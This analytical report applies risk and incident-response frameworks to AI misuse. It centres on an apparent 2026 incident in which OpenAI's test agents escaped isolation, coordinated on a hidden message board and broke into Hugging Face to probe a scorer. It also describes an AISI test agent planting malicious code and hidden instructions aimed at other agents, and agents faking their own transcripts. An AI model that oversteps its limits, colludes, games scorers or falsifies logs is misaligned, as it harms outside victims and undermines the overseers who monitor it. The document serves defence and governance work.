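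Some of Anthropic's scoring method would carry over to biological misuse better than its list of techniques. Adding the parts of a score is especially sensible there, because a developer needs to act long before there is a victim. But the weights would need to change, because ARiES gives extra points for tools that automate actions on a computer, and a user asking for biological help might get most of it from an ordinary chat.

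### Influence operations

Influence operations, such as covert propaganda campaigns, are easier to discuss in public. DISARM, an open framework modelled on ATT&CK, already lists the methods of disinformation campaigns and possible responses. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also produced F3, a framework for fraud. Neither deals only with AI, but a developer could use them to label misuse the way Anthropic used ATT&CK.

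The labels would be harder to apply. Stealing passwords is suspicious whoever does it, but a request for 50 comments in different voices could come from a propagandist, an advertising agency or a novelist. The network of fake accounts that posts the comments usually reveals the propagandist, but the model's developer may never see that network. The effects are also difficult to measure, since a campaign can produce millions of posts without changing anyone's mind.

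AI changes the scale of propaganda even more than the scale of hacking. A propagandist who used to write 20 posts a day and now produces 20,000 with AI is still using the same technique, so a useful database would have to record the number of posts and how many real people they reached.

The catalogue that Ee and colleagues wanted exists only in parts. ATT&CK covers hacking, DISARM covers disinformation and F3 covers fraud, but they don't form a common taxonomy of what people do with frontier models. AI companies also publish reports on misuse of their own products. It isn't clear whether the Frontier Model Forum or its members keep a private shared catalogue. If they followed the advice on limiting access, outsiders might not know it exists.

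### National Critical Functions

Under the seventh recommendation, CISA would assess how badly each of the most vulnerable National Critical Functions, such as supplying water and distributing electricity, could be disrupted if the AI systems it relies on failed or were attacked. CISA would also assess how exposed each function is to people attacking it with AI.

Ee and colleagues followed the example of a RAND study of climate change, which looked at 27 of the 55 functions and projected the risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. It found that public safety and water supply were at the greatest risk, and that a failure in electricity distribution was the most likely to spread to other functions. AI changes too quickly for projections to 2100, so Ee and colleagues suggested looking only 5 to 10 years ahead. They also wanted estimates of the risk that would remain after countermeasures.

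It isn't clear whether CISA has carried out this assessment. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, published related AI guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure. The guidelines drew on CISA's analysis of risk assessments from individual sectors, and they covered attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. Their scope is close to the two questions from Ee and colleagues, but they are general and don't rank the functions most at risk. The executive order behind the sector assessments required agencies to repeat them at least once a year, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

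Water supply would be a good function to start with. Besides the Mexican case, version 20 of ATT&CK includes new campaign entries on attacks against US water utilities. CISA could use the techniques in these entries to test which utilities an attacker could break into, and then estimate how much faster an attacker with an AI agent could do it.

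## Can these frameworks handle incidents that an AI agent causes uninstructed?

In the attacks described so far, a person decided to attack someone, even if an AI model carried out most of the attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems although nobody had told them to. Existing frameworks deal fairly well with the practical response to such an incident, including cutting off access and rebuilding damaged systems. They are weaker where they depend on knowing who the attacker is and what the attacker wants.

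### An unusual kind of insider

Security teams mostly plan for outside attackers and insiders who misuse their access. An AI agent looks more like an insider, because the developer gives it an account, a computer and tools. But insider programmes deal with people. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* describes advice on working with individuals who may be moving towards harmful behaviour, and on managing the risks when employees leave on bad terms. This advice doesn't help with an agent that runs for a few days alongside a thousand copies of itself.

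Unlike an employer, the developer can record everything the agent does, including the reasoning it writes out as it works (its "chain of thought"), and can stop the agent at any time. The victim can't do either, and can observe only the break-in itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a "flag", as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other.

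Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves.

The agents got around their isolation and shared information on an unauthorised message board. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

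The timeline below combines OpenAI's dates with those from Hugging Face's report, as Dubach summarises them on a personal website.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents set up the main message board |
| 9 | An agent takes over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
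| 12 | They gain wide control over several groups of its servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access, and agents turn to OpenAI's own network |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

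### Why did the agents do it?

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR instead thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. The agents didn't need to steal answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw.

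OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check. Hundreds of agents therefore broke into a company without any benefit to their scores.

METR's explanation is probably the better one, because its team read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. However, the team relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the transcripts, and describes those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The two explanations may also fit different moments. For example, OpenAI describes the agent that broke into the Modal application on 9 July as looking for solutions.

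The motive matters for defence because an unusual one is hard to guess. A threat model that starts from what attackers usually want, such as customers' data, wouldn't have included 700 agents searching a company's servers for clues about a scoring program.

### Missed warnings and a late discovery

Hugging Face had contained the attack and told law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it.

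Safeguards on commercial AI models then hindered Hugging Face's investigation because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and ran it on its own hardware to reconstruct the events. This also kept the stolen credentials in its logs from leaving the company. Other likely victims could arrange access to a suitable model in advance.

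OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy agent activity caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and allowed testing to resume, but the leaders of that response didn't understand the significance of the communication between agents. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes missed signals, based on the company's technical report. METR didn't examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, so this account comes from OpenAI itself.

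Much of this was an ordinary failure to pass on information, which the CSF already covers. But the early July response also shows why a separate incident category could help. If someone had been required to ask what the agents were trying to do, as well as what had broken, senior people might have learned of the message board before the tests restarted.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October NIST, NSA and CISA created such a category. The National Law Review sets out their two definitions:

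- In an **"SI control incident"**, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. These limits may define the task or protect human oversight.
- An **"SI control near-miss"** is an event that didn't become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A control incident doesn't have to cause harm, so the category is much broader than "loss of control", which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines partly by its unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Not requiring harm also lets operators act earlier. OpenAI's first recorded message between agents, a request for a missing file on 12 May, might have counted as a near-miss. The unauthorised internet access later that month was arguably already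 an incident.

The agencies built their ten practices on the CSF and on SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the guide as a Community Profile of CSF 2.0, so that incident response became part of an organisation's wider risk management. The October document refers to CSF outcomes throughout, which should make it easier for existing security teams to use.

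| Stage | Practices | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Limits access, sends network traffic through a monitored gateway, holds drills and assesses the risk before each run or group of runs |
| Detect | 3–4 | Defines each agent's boundaries, monitors the model and its machines, and tests the monitors |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserves weights and logs, stops the agents involved and pauses similar ones |
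| Recover | 7 | Rebuilds from verified copies and confirms that containment works before restarting |
| Report | 8–10 | Informs affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Most of this would be familiar to anyone who has used SP 800-61, but a few instructions are specific to AI agents. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes often. They should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. Any AI model they use to check the facts of an incident should come from a different model family than the one involved.

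Developers should also take care when an incident happens during training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training had reinforced it. Rebuilding a server doesn't remove a tendency like that from the model's weights. But if the developer penalises every run in which a monitor catches an agent cheating, it may train the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

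Practice 7 could have made the biggest difference in July. Under it, OpenAI would have replayed the earlier incident to see whether its new controls caught it. The replay might not have revealed the new route that agents found on 8 July, but OpenAI would at least have had to work out what the agents had been doing. However, the practices appeared three months after the incident, so we would expect them to suit it, and that tells us little about how they would work in a different one.

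The practices focus on training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". Organisations that deploy agents can also consult *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) released in May with the NSA and agencies from four other countries.

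### What counts as "uninstructed"?

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The agencies count prompt injection as instruction because the directions come from an attacker, and they treat deliberately backdoored models the same way.

The Hugging Face attack as a whole fits the definition easily. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only the software in their tasks. In its reasoning, one agent described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope".

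The word "uninstructed" is harder to apply to each agent separately. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but paused after concluding that it shouldn't. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The second agent wasn't the operator, but it may count as an adversarial source. If it does, the first agent was acting on instructions, and its part in the attack would fall outside the definition.

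This could affect many agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent. Since no person started the attack, the best solution is to judge the group as a whole, which the definition allows because it refers to "one or more" agents.

During a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that an unrelated open-source project was connected to its task. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into the project, using a false identity to vouch for its own work. It also posted hidden instructions addressed to other people's AI coding agents. A bystander spotted the malicious code, the project's maintainer rejected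 it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Suppose a coding agent had obeyed the hidden instructions. AISI's agent would have acted uninstructed, and the coding agent would have been compromised by prompt injection. The same event would have been a control incident for AISI and a cybersecurity incident for the coding agent's owner. Each could classify its own incident correctly and still miss the connection, unless their reports referred to each other.

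The case also depends heavily on the word "implicit" in the definition. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (2026) that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and that Anthropic pointed out there were no specific restrictions on its use. It seems reasonable to expect an agent not to deceive strangers even without a written rule against it. But operators will disagree about less obvious cases, so they should write down the limits before a test begins.

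### Could responders tell the difference in time?

To show that an action was uninstructed, investigators have to rule out every hidden instruction the agent might have read, which is rarely possible in the first few hours. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until five days after its disclosure. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR's team made three visits between 29 July and 16 August, revising its understanding as it received more data. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months.

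The evidence may also be false. The agents in the July incident researched ways to alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it small in scale.

Responders should therefore choose their first steps without waiting to learn the cause. If a prompt injection caused the incident, they may only need to stop the agents that read the poisoned page. If the model's own tendencies caused it, any copy of the model could do the same thing. A developer that wrongly assumes injection may leave hundreds of dangerous agents running, while one that wrongly assumes uninstructed behaviour mostly loses some computing time. During testing, it makes sense to assume the behaviour was uninstructed and pause every similar agent.

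That rule is harder to follow once customers depend on the agents. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that poor visibility into an AI incident can lead to excessive shutdowns of whole systems. A hospital that paused every agent after one strange action might harm patients, so it would need a way to withdraw only the riskiest permissions.

The cause still matters later, when the developer has to decide between blocking a source of injections and retraining the model. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* makes a good case for structured reports that record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence and the effects. Organisations could then compare incidents even if they disagreed about how to categorise them.

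### NIST's plan to revise SP 800-61

SP 800-61 covers only cybersecurity incidents, as Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told participants at NIST's May workshop. NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises the workshop, includes a road map for going further. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update the guide and is considering two parts:

- **Part A** would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems.
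- **Part B**, which is less certain, would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

The split follows two lines of work that NIST presented at the workshop. Its examples of misuse and malfunction ranged from helping someone make a biological weapon to hallucinations and "reward hacking", where a model earns a high score by cheating. It would be hard to cover all of these with one set of instructions. The working definition also required an AI system to have caused harm, so neither AISI's case nor a near-miss would have qualified. NIST should drop that requirement if it writes Part B.

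The Hugging Face incident would belong in both parts, since it combined a break-in with behaviour nobody intended. It would be sensible for both to begin with the same steps for containing an incident and preserving evidence, so that a team can act before it knows the cause.

NIST also plans to look at SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, and to set up a community for exchanging lessons about AI incidents. Task Group 8 of its AI consortium will discuss how to monitor and contain agents. ExecutiveGov reports that members of this group commented on the October practices. The road map has no deadlines.

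### What carries over from the older frameworks

Least privilege works much as before, because an agent can't misuse a credential it can't access. But permissions are often too coarse to express a task's limits. For example, an operator may want an agent to read an open-source project's code but not contact the maintainer, and ordinary access to the project's website may allow both.

Logging is even more useful here than in a normal investigation because the developer can record the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The agent must not have access to the logs, and investigators should compare them with records from the systems it used. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticises the October practices for omitting identity systems, which hold login and permission records, from the layers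 to monitor. His company has a commercial interest in security, but he's right that these records provide evidence the agent didn't write. However, workshop participants noted that stored prompts and outputs may contain sensitive information.

**Containment** has to cover the agent's permissions on every service it can use. ExecutiveGov lists "authorization-scoped containment" and revoking credentials among the areas that need more work. Containment may not be the only reason the July attack ended. Many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut off access, and METR doesn't know why.

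**Recovery** still means rebuilding from clean copies and replacing stolen credentials, as Hugging Face did. The developer also has to decide whether the model is safe to run again. OpenAI quarantined the weights of its research model.

### Speed, intent and testing

Older response plans usually leave people time to meet and decide. Dubach gives a total of 17,613 agent actions in Hugging Face's report, from early on 9 July to 13 July. That is an average of 150 to 190 an hour, depending on when on the 13th Hugging Face cut off access. An hour-long meeting about whether to intervene would have allowed about that many more actions, so developers need automatic shutdowns for at least the clearest violations.

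Faster shutdowns wouldn't have been enough, though, because eleven days passed between the start of the main message board and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. In other incidents cited by the Mitiga executive, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The main problem in these cases was noticing the incident or telling the victim.

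Investigators also tend to assume that an attacker's goal stays roughly the same, so that early actions help predict later ones. The July agents began with separate hacking tasks, moved on to cheating, and in some cases helped the group in ways that set back their own tasks. A monitor that only compared each action with the agent's original task would flag the change but couldn't predict what the agent would do next. Monitoring the agents' messages to each other would have been more informative.

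Testing a hacking agent can be more dangerous than running it in live operations, because testers remove safeguards to see what the model can do. Security teams often treat test environments as less dangerous. In 10 of AISI's 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. One agent took most of these actions, which included attempts to deceive real people. Because of that, and because the safeguards were off, the result isn't a failure rate for public products. A developer should still give a high-risk test the same monitoring, on-call staff and authority to shut things down as a live service, and have a way to contact outsiders whom an agent might reach.

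## What does a gap analysis with these approaches find, and what does it miss?

In a gap analysis, someone compares an organisation's safeguards or promises with the entries in a framework to find entries that have no matching safeguard or promise. Ee and colleagues did this for the promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Their most important finding was that the companies had promised a lot of testing but hadn't promised to act on the results. A similar analysis of the September 2026 promises finds different gaps, but that one remains.

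The method is quick and good at spotting omissions like this. It is much worse at showing whether a safeguard works, or whether several safeguards would fail for the same reason.

### The July 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments. Ee and colleagues matched seven of the commitments to subcategories of the AI RMF and to phases of their own lifecycle model. They left out an eighth, on using AI to address society's greatest challenges, because they considered it too general.

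| Commitment | AI RMF subcategories | Lifecycle phase |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and external security testing before release | Govern 2.1; Map 2.3 and 4.1; Measure 1.1, 1.3, 2.3 and 2.7 | Evaluate and mitigate |
| Sharing information on safety and on attempts to get past safeguards | Govern 4.2, 4.3, 5.1, 5.2 | Several |
| Protecting model weights from intruders and insiders | None; fits the CSF better | Several |
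| Ways for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities | Measure 3.1, 3.3 | Operate and monitor |
| Ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks | Govern 4.2; Measure 2.9; Manage 3.2 | Evaluate and mitigate |
| Public reports on capabilities, limits and appropriate uses | Govern 4.2, 4.3; Map 2.1, 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 | Staged deployment |
| Research on societal risks | Govern 4.2; Map 4.1, 5.1, 5.2 | Plan and design |

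Ee and colleagues concluded that the commitments covered Map and Measure fairly well, along with the parts of Govern about communicating risks and listening to outsiders. The commitments included almost nothing on Manage and little on risk policies, accountability or the workforce (Govern 1 to 3). They suggested that future commitments or legislation add reviews before deployment, monitoring and incident response after deployment, and governance that supports a culture of risk management.

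The missing reviews matter most because a company could test a model for biological risk, get an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking a commitment. The commitments also didn't include the risk thresholds that Barrett and colleagues recommend under Map 1.5, so there was no agreed definition of an alarming result.

In the lifecycle pass, most of the promised work came late. Five commitments each belonged to a single phase, and four of those fell in evaluation or later. None was specifically about collecting data or training the model, although protecting weights would also apply during training.

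Ee and colleagues left the threat-based approach out of their gap analysis because they had too little material to apply it. In 2023, ATLAS had limited detail on frontier models, and nobody had written the catalogue of "effect on world" attacks that they were proposing. The omission was reasonable, but it left the analysis without the approach they considered best at anticipating misuse. They also didn't check whether each area had several independent safeguards, because the commitments were brief and the field was young.

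### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. It creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. The accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits", and the companies also agree to meet to develop standards. The mapping below is an independent reading of that text and doesn't come from the White House, the companies or Ee and colleagues.

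| Part of the accord | AI RMF subcategories | Lifecycle phase |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor capabilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways | Measure 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 3.1; Manage 1.3, 4.1 | Train and align; staged deployment; operate and monitor |
| An internal team that checks the controls and gets problems fixed | Govern 1.5, 2.1; Measure 1.2 | Several |
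| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Measure 1.2, 1.3 | Several |
| An independent board committee that receives reports and ensures that problems are fixed | Govern 1.5, 2.3 | Several |
| Meetings to set standards and best practices | Govern 4.3 | Several |

Counting the different subcategories in each mapping gives this comparison:

| Function | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
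|---|---|---|
| Govern | 5 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Map | 8 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Measure | 7 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| Manage | 1 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| **Total** | **21 of 72** | **12 of 72** |

The accord covers fewer outcomes, but it addresses two of the gaps from 2023. It assigns responsibility for checking the controls, up to the board, and it extends monitoring into deployment. The main loss is under Map, where the accord has no provision for companies to publish their models' capabilities and limits or to research effects on society.

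In the lifecycle analysis, the accord does better than the commitments at the training and post-release stages, but it has nothing specific to planning or data collection. It doesn't require companies to finish any particular test before release, although monitoring during training would normally produce some results by then.

A threat-based gap analysis is easier than it was in 2023 because real cases now exist. The table below uses six threats from earlier sections and is again an independent reading.

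| Threat | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Specific commitment, including insiders | Not among the four layers |
| Someone poisons the training data | No specific measure | No specific measure, though monitoring might reveal the effects |
| Users get past the safeguards | Companies share information, and outsiders can report flaws | No specific measure |
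| Criminals use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Testing before release | Monitoring in training and deployment, with chemical threats named too |
| Propagandists use a model to deceive the public | Labels for AI-generated content | Not mentioned |
| An agent breaks into other systems uninstructed | At most, testing before release | Specific commitment |

An uninstructed agent isn't strictly an attacker, but Ee and colleagues counted it as one. The differences partly reflect recent events. The companies signed the accord two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they promised to prevent that kind of incident. The accord omits the earlier promise to protect model weights. It mentions cybersecurity, but as an area in which companies monitor what their models can do, so reading it as a promise to guard the weights would be a stretch.

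The analysis covers public pledges, so it shows what outsiders could hold the companies to, but not necessarily what the companies do. All the signatories may guard their model weights carefully without having promised to.

The accord leaves the most serious gap from 2023 open. It requires the board committee to ensure that the company fixes any problems, but it doesn't require anyone to hold a model back until then, or give the committee the power to do so. Other arrangements might partly fill this gap. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president had ordered a voluntary scheme in June under which the government could examine frontier models before their public release.

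Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, when they met with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date. The auditor could therefore spend its first month without the standards it will later need to check. The standards could still be the most useful part of the accord if they include a limit on risk that would stop a release.

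### How much depends on who does the mapping?

The claim that the 2023 commitments covered Map and Measure well depends on whether we count categories or subcategories. Ee and colleagues counted a category as covered if at least one of its subcategories matched a commitment, which gives 7 of the 9 categories in Map and Measure, or 78%. The commitments cover only 15 of the 40 subcategories, or 38%.

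Individual assignments are just as debatable. Ee and colleagues called Map 1 uncovered in their text but counted it as covered in a footnote. They did not match protecting model weights to any AI RMF subcategory, but Barrett and colleagues later listed their resources on protecting weights under Measure 2.7.

The mapping of the accord has the same problem. A generous reader could add Map 5.1, because a company can't monitor biological risk without working out what harm its model could do. They could also add Manage 2.4, because keeping an agent from hacking may mean switching it off. A strict reader could remove Govern 2.3, because it is about executives and not the board, and Measure 2.7, because the accord is more about what models do than about attacks on them. The total could therefore range from 10 to 14, and the generous reading would include one Map subcategory instead of none.

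As a precaution, two people can map the same document separately and publish their disagreements. Both would probably find the gap in release decisions, because only a very generous reading of "remediated" yields a release rule in the accord.

A filled cell also doesn't show how strong the measure is. An auditor could spend 500 hours trying to help an agent escape from its test environment, or could only read the written policy. Either would count toward Measure 1.3, and the accord allows either. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't specify a single testing method or a common government-appointed auditor.

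Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that waiting for mature research on AI risk could take decades, so companies might reduce risk faster by trying rough commitments and improving them. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve open questions.

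By that standard, the accord's record is mixed. It improved on the 2023 commitments in governance and monitoring, but more than three years later it hadn't settled what test result should stop a release. A gap analysis would track this kind of progress well if each cell also recorded who had tested the safeguard, how hard they tried and what they found.

### Problems that remain after all three passes

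Some harms have no attacker and no single organisation responsible for them. If thousands of hospitals and banks rely on one model and it fails, the developer, its customers and their regulators could all have prevented part of the damage. The developer can record this risk under Map 5.1, but it can't make a hospital keep a backup for the model.

Ee and colleagues knew their approaches were for developers and called for a separate strategy for society at large, involving chip suppliers, operators of critical infrastructure, security agencies and perhaps international bodies. Their model was the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US body that made more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity, many of which became law. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force might do some of this work. According to Crowell & Moring, it will consult infrastructure providers, consumers and AI companies,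 and report on risks and opportunities by about 1 February 2027, within 120 days of its creation on 4 October.

A gap analysis of one company will also miss the effects of competition. Two developers might each prefer to spend three more months on testing if the other did too. If neither trusts the other to wait, both release early. A gap analysis of each company would list insufficient testing as that company's failing, but the remedy would be an agreement between them or a rule that applied to both.

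A gap analysis can show that a company has no limit on acceptable risk, but not what the limit should be. Even sensible individual limits can add up to something the public wouldn't accept. If each of the accord's six signatories tolerated a 1% chance per year of causing a major incident, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 5.9%.

All six could be within their own limits, and nobody would be responsible for the total.

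### Safety techniques with shared weaknesses

Defence in depth only works well if the layers fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined this for seven techniques that are meant to make AI models safe through training or design. They compared each technique with seven "failure modes", meaning conditions in which it has a non-negligible chance of failing:

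- the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't use it
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with each other
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely
- checking an answer isn't much easier than producing it
- models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways

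The last column below counts the failure modes that apply to each technique in Dung and Mai's summary table.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they like | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | Another model does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
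| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and answers questions but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
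| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined work | 2 |

The overlaps between techniques' failure modes matter more than the totals. RLHF and RLAIF share five of the seven failure modes, so using both gives a developer less protection than two layers would suggest. Debate and representation engineering share only dangerous generalisation, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore consider debate and representation engineering a promising pair. However, they know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system, and it isn't clear that the two techniques would work together.

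The techniques with the fewest failure modes also tend to be expensive, a cost Dung and Mai call a "safety tax". As an extreme example, developers could avoid catastrophe by building only systems as weak as those of 2010, but many would refuse because more capable systems are so valuable. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for Scientist AI or iterated amplification while they fear falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might. Competition can therefore push developers towards the cheaper techniques, which mostly fail together.

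These results are tentative. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory", and they based it on theory and published research rather than experiments. Their table and text also disagree in places. In the text, they treat sudden capability gains as a problem for Scientist AI, but in the table they mark this as unclear. They also describe iterated amplification as open to deception and collusion in the text but not in the table. Counting failure modes has the same weakness as counting subcategories, because one likely failure may matter more than five unlikely ones.

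Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they think could add useful variety. A limit on network access probably would, because it holds whether or not training has gone well. Several people checking the same evidence would add less, and the accord's layers could easily end up working that way.

Suppose a company's monitoring misses 20 of every 100 serious problems. The internal team finds half of those, and the outside auditor finds half of the rest, which leaves 5. But suppose that 10 of the 20 leave no trace in the logs and test results that everyone uses, perhaps because the model has hidden a capability. Then the number that nobody finds is

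10 + (10 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 12.5.

The board committee wouldn't help with those 10 either, because it relies on reports from the others. An auditor that ran its own tests with its own tools would add more protection than one that reviewed the company's tests.

### System-level hazard analysis

Engineers in other industries have methods for finding failures that a checklist misses. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. It is based on the idea that an accident can happen even when every component does its job, because of how the components and people interact. Analysts work through four steps:

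1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous situations that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each instruction, ask how it could be unsafe: if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes too early or too late, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long.
4. Work out why each of these might happen, and add rules or design changes to prevent it.

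The decision to resume testing at OpenAI in early July 2026 shows what this could add. The loss to prevent is damage to an outside company, and the hazard is that hacking agents can reach the internet. The instruction "resume testing" is unsafe if someone gives it before anyone understands how the agents have been communicating.

In the fourth step, analysts would ask why a competent team might do that. One answer is that the team learns only what has broken, so the analysts would add a rule that nobody restarts a test until someone has explained what the agents were trying to do. A gap analysis could easily have missed the need for this rule, because OpenAI's security team did respond and the analysis would have marked incident response as covered.

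This example benefits from hindsight. Before July, analysts might not have drawn a line on the diagram from one agent to hundreds of others, and STPA only covers connections in the diagram. The work also grows quickly. A system with 50 kinds of instruction gives 50 × 4 = 200 questions in the third step, each with several possible causes, and the developer has to revisit many of them whenever it gives its agents a new tool. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

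### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators require one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer has to show that the system is safe, and a reviewer looks for weak points in the argument.

For the July tests, the main claim might have been that the agents couldn't harm anyone outside OpenAI. It would have rested on narrower claims, which a reviewer could have compared with what OpenAI's staff had already seen.

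| Claim | Evidence against it before 8 July |
|---|---|
| The agents can't reach the internet | A team saw agents reach it in late May |
| The agents can't coordinate with each other | The same team saw them using a message board |
| Staff would notice a serious breach and stop it quickly | Responders to the 4 July outage missed the significance of the messages |

A reviewer with this information should have rejected the safety case. Under the AI RMF, OpenAI could have filled three cells in the gap analysis by reporting isolation, monitoring and a response team. But a safety case is only useful if the reviewer sees the unfavourable evidence, and in July the people who had that evidence were on a different team from the people who needed it.

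Long arguments are also weaker than they look. If the main claim depends on five narrower ones, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each independently, the confidence that all five hold is only

0.95^5 ≈ 77%.

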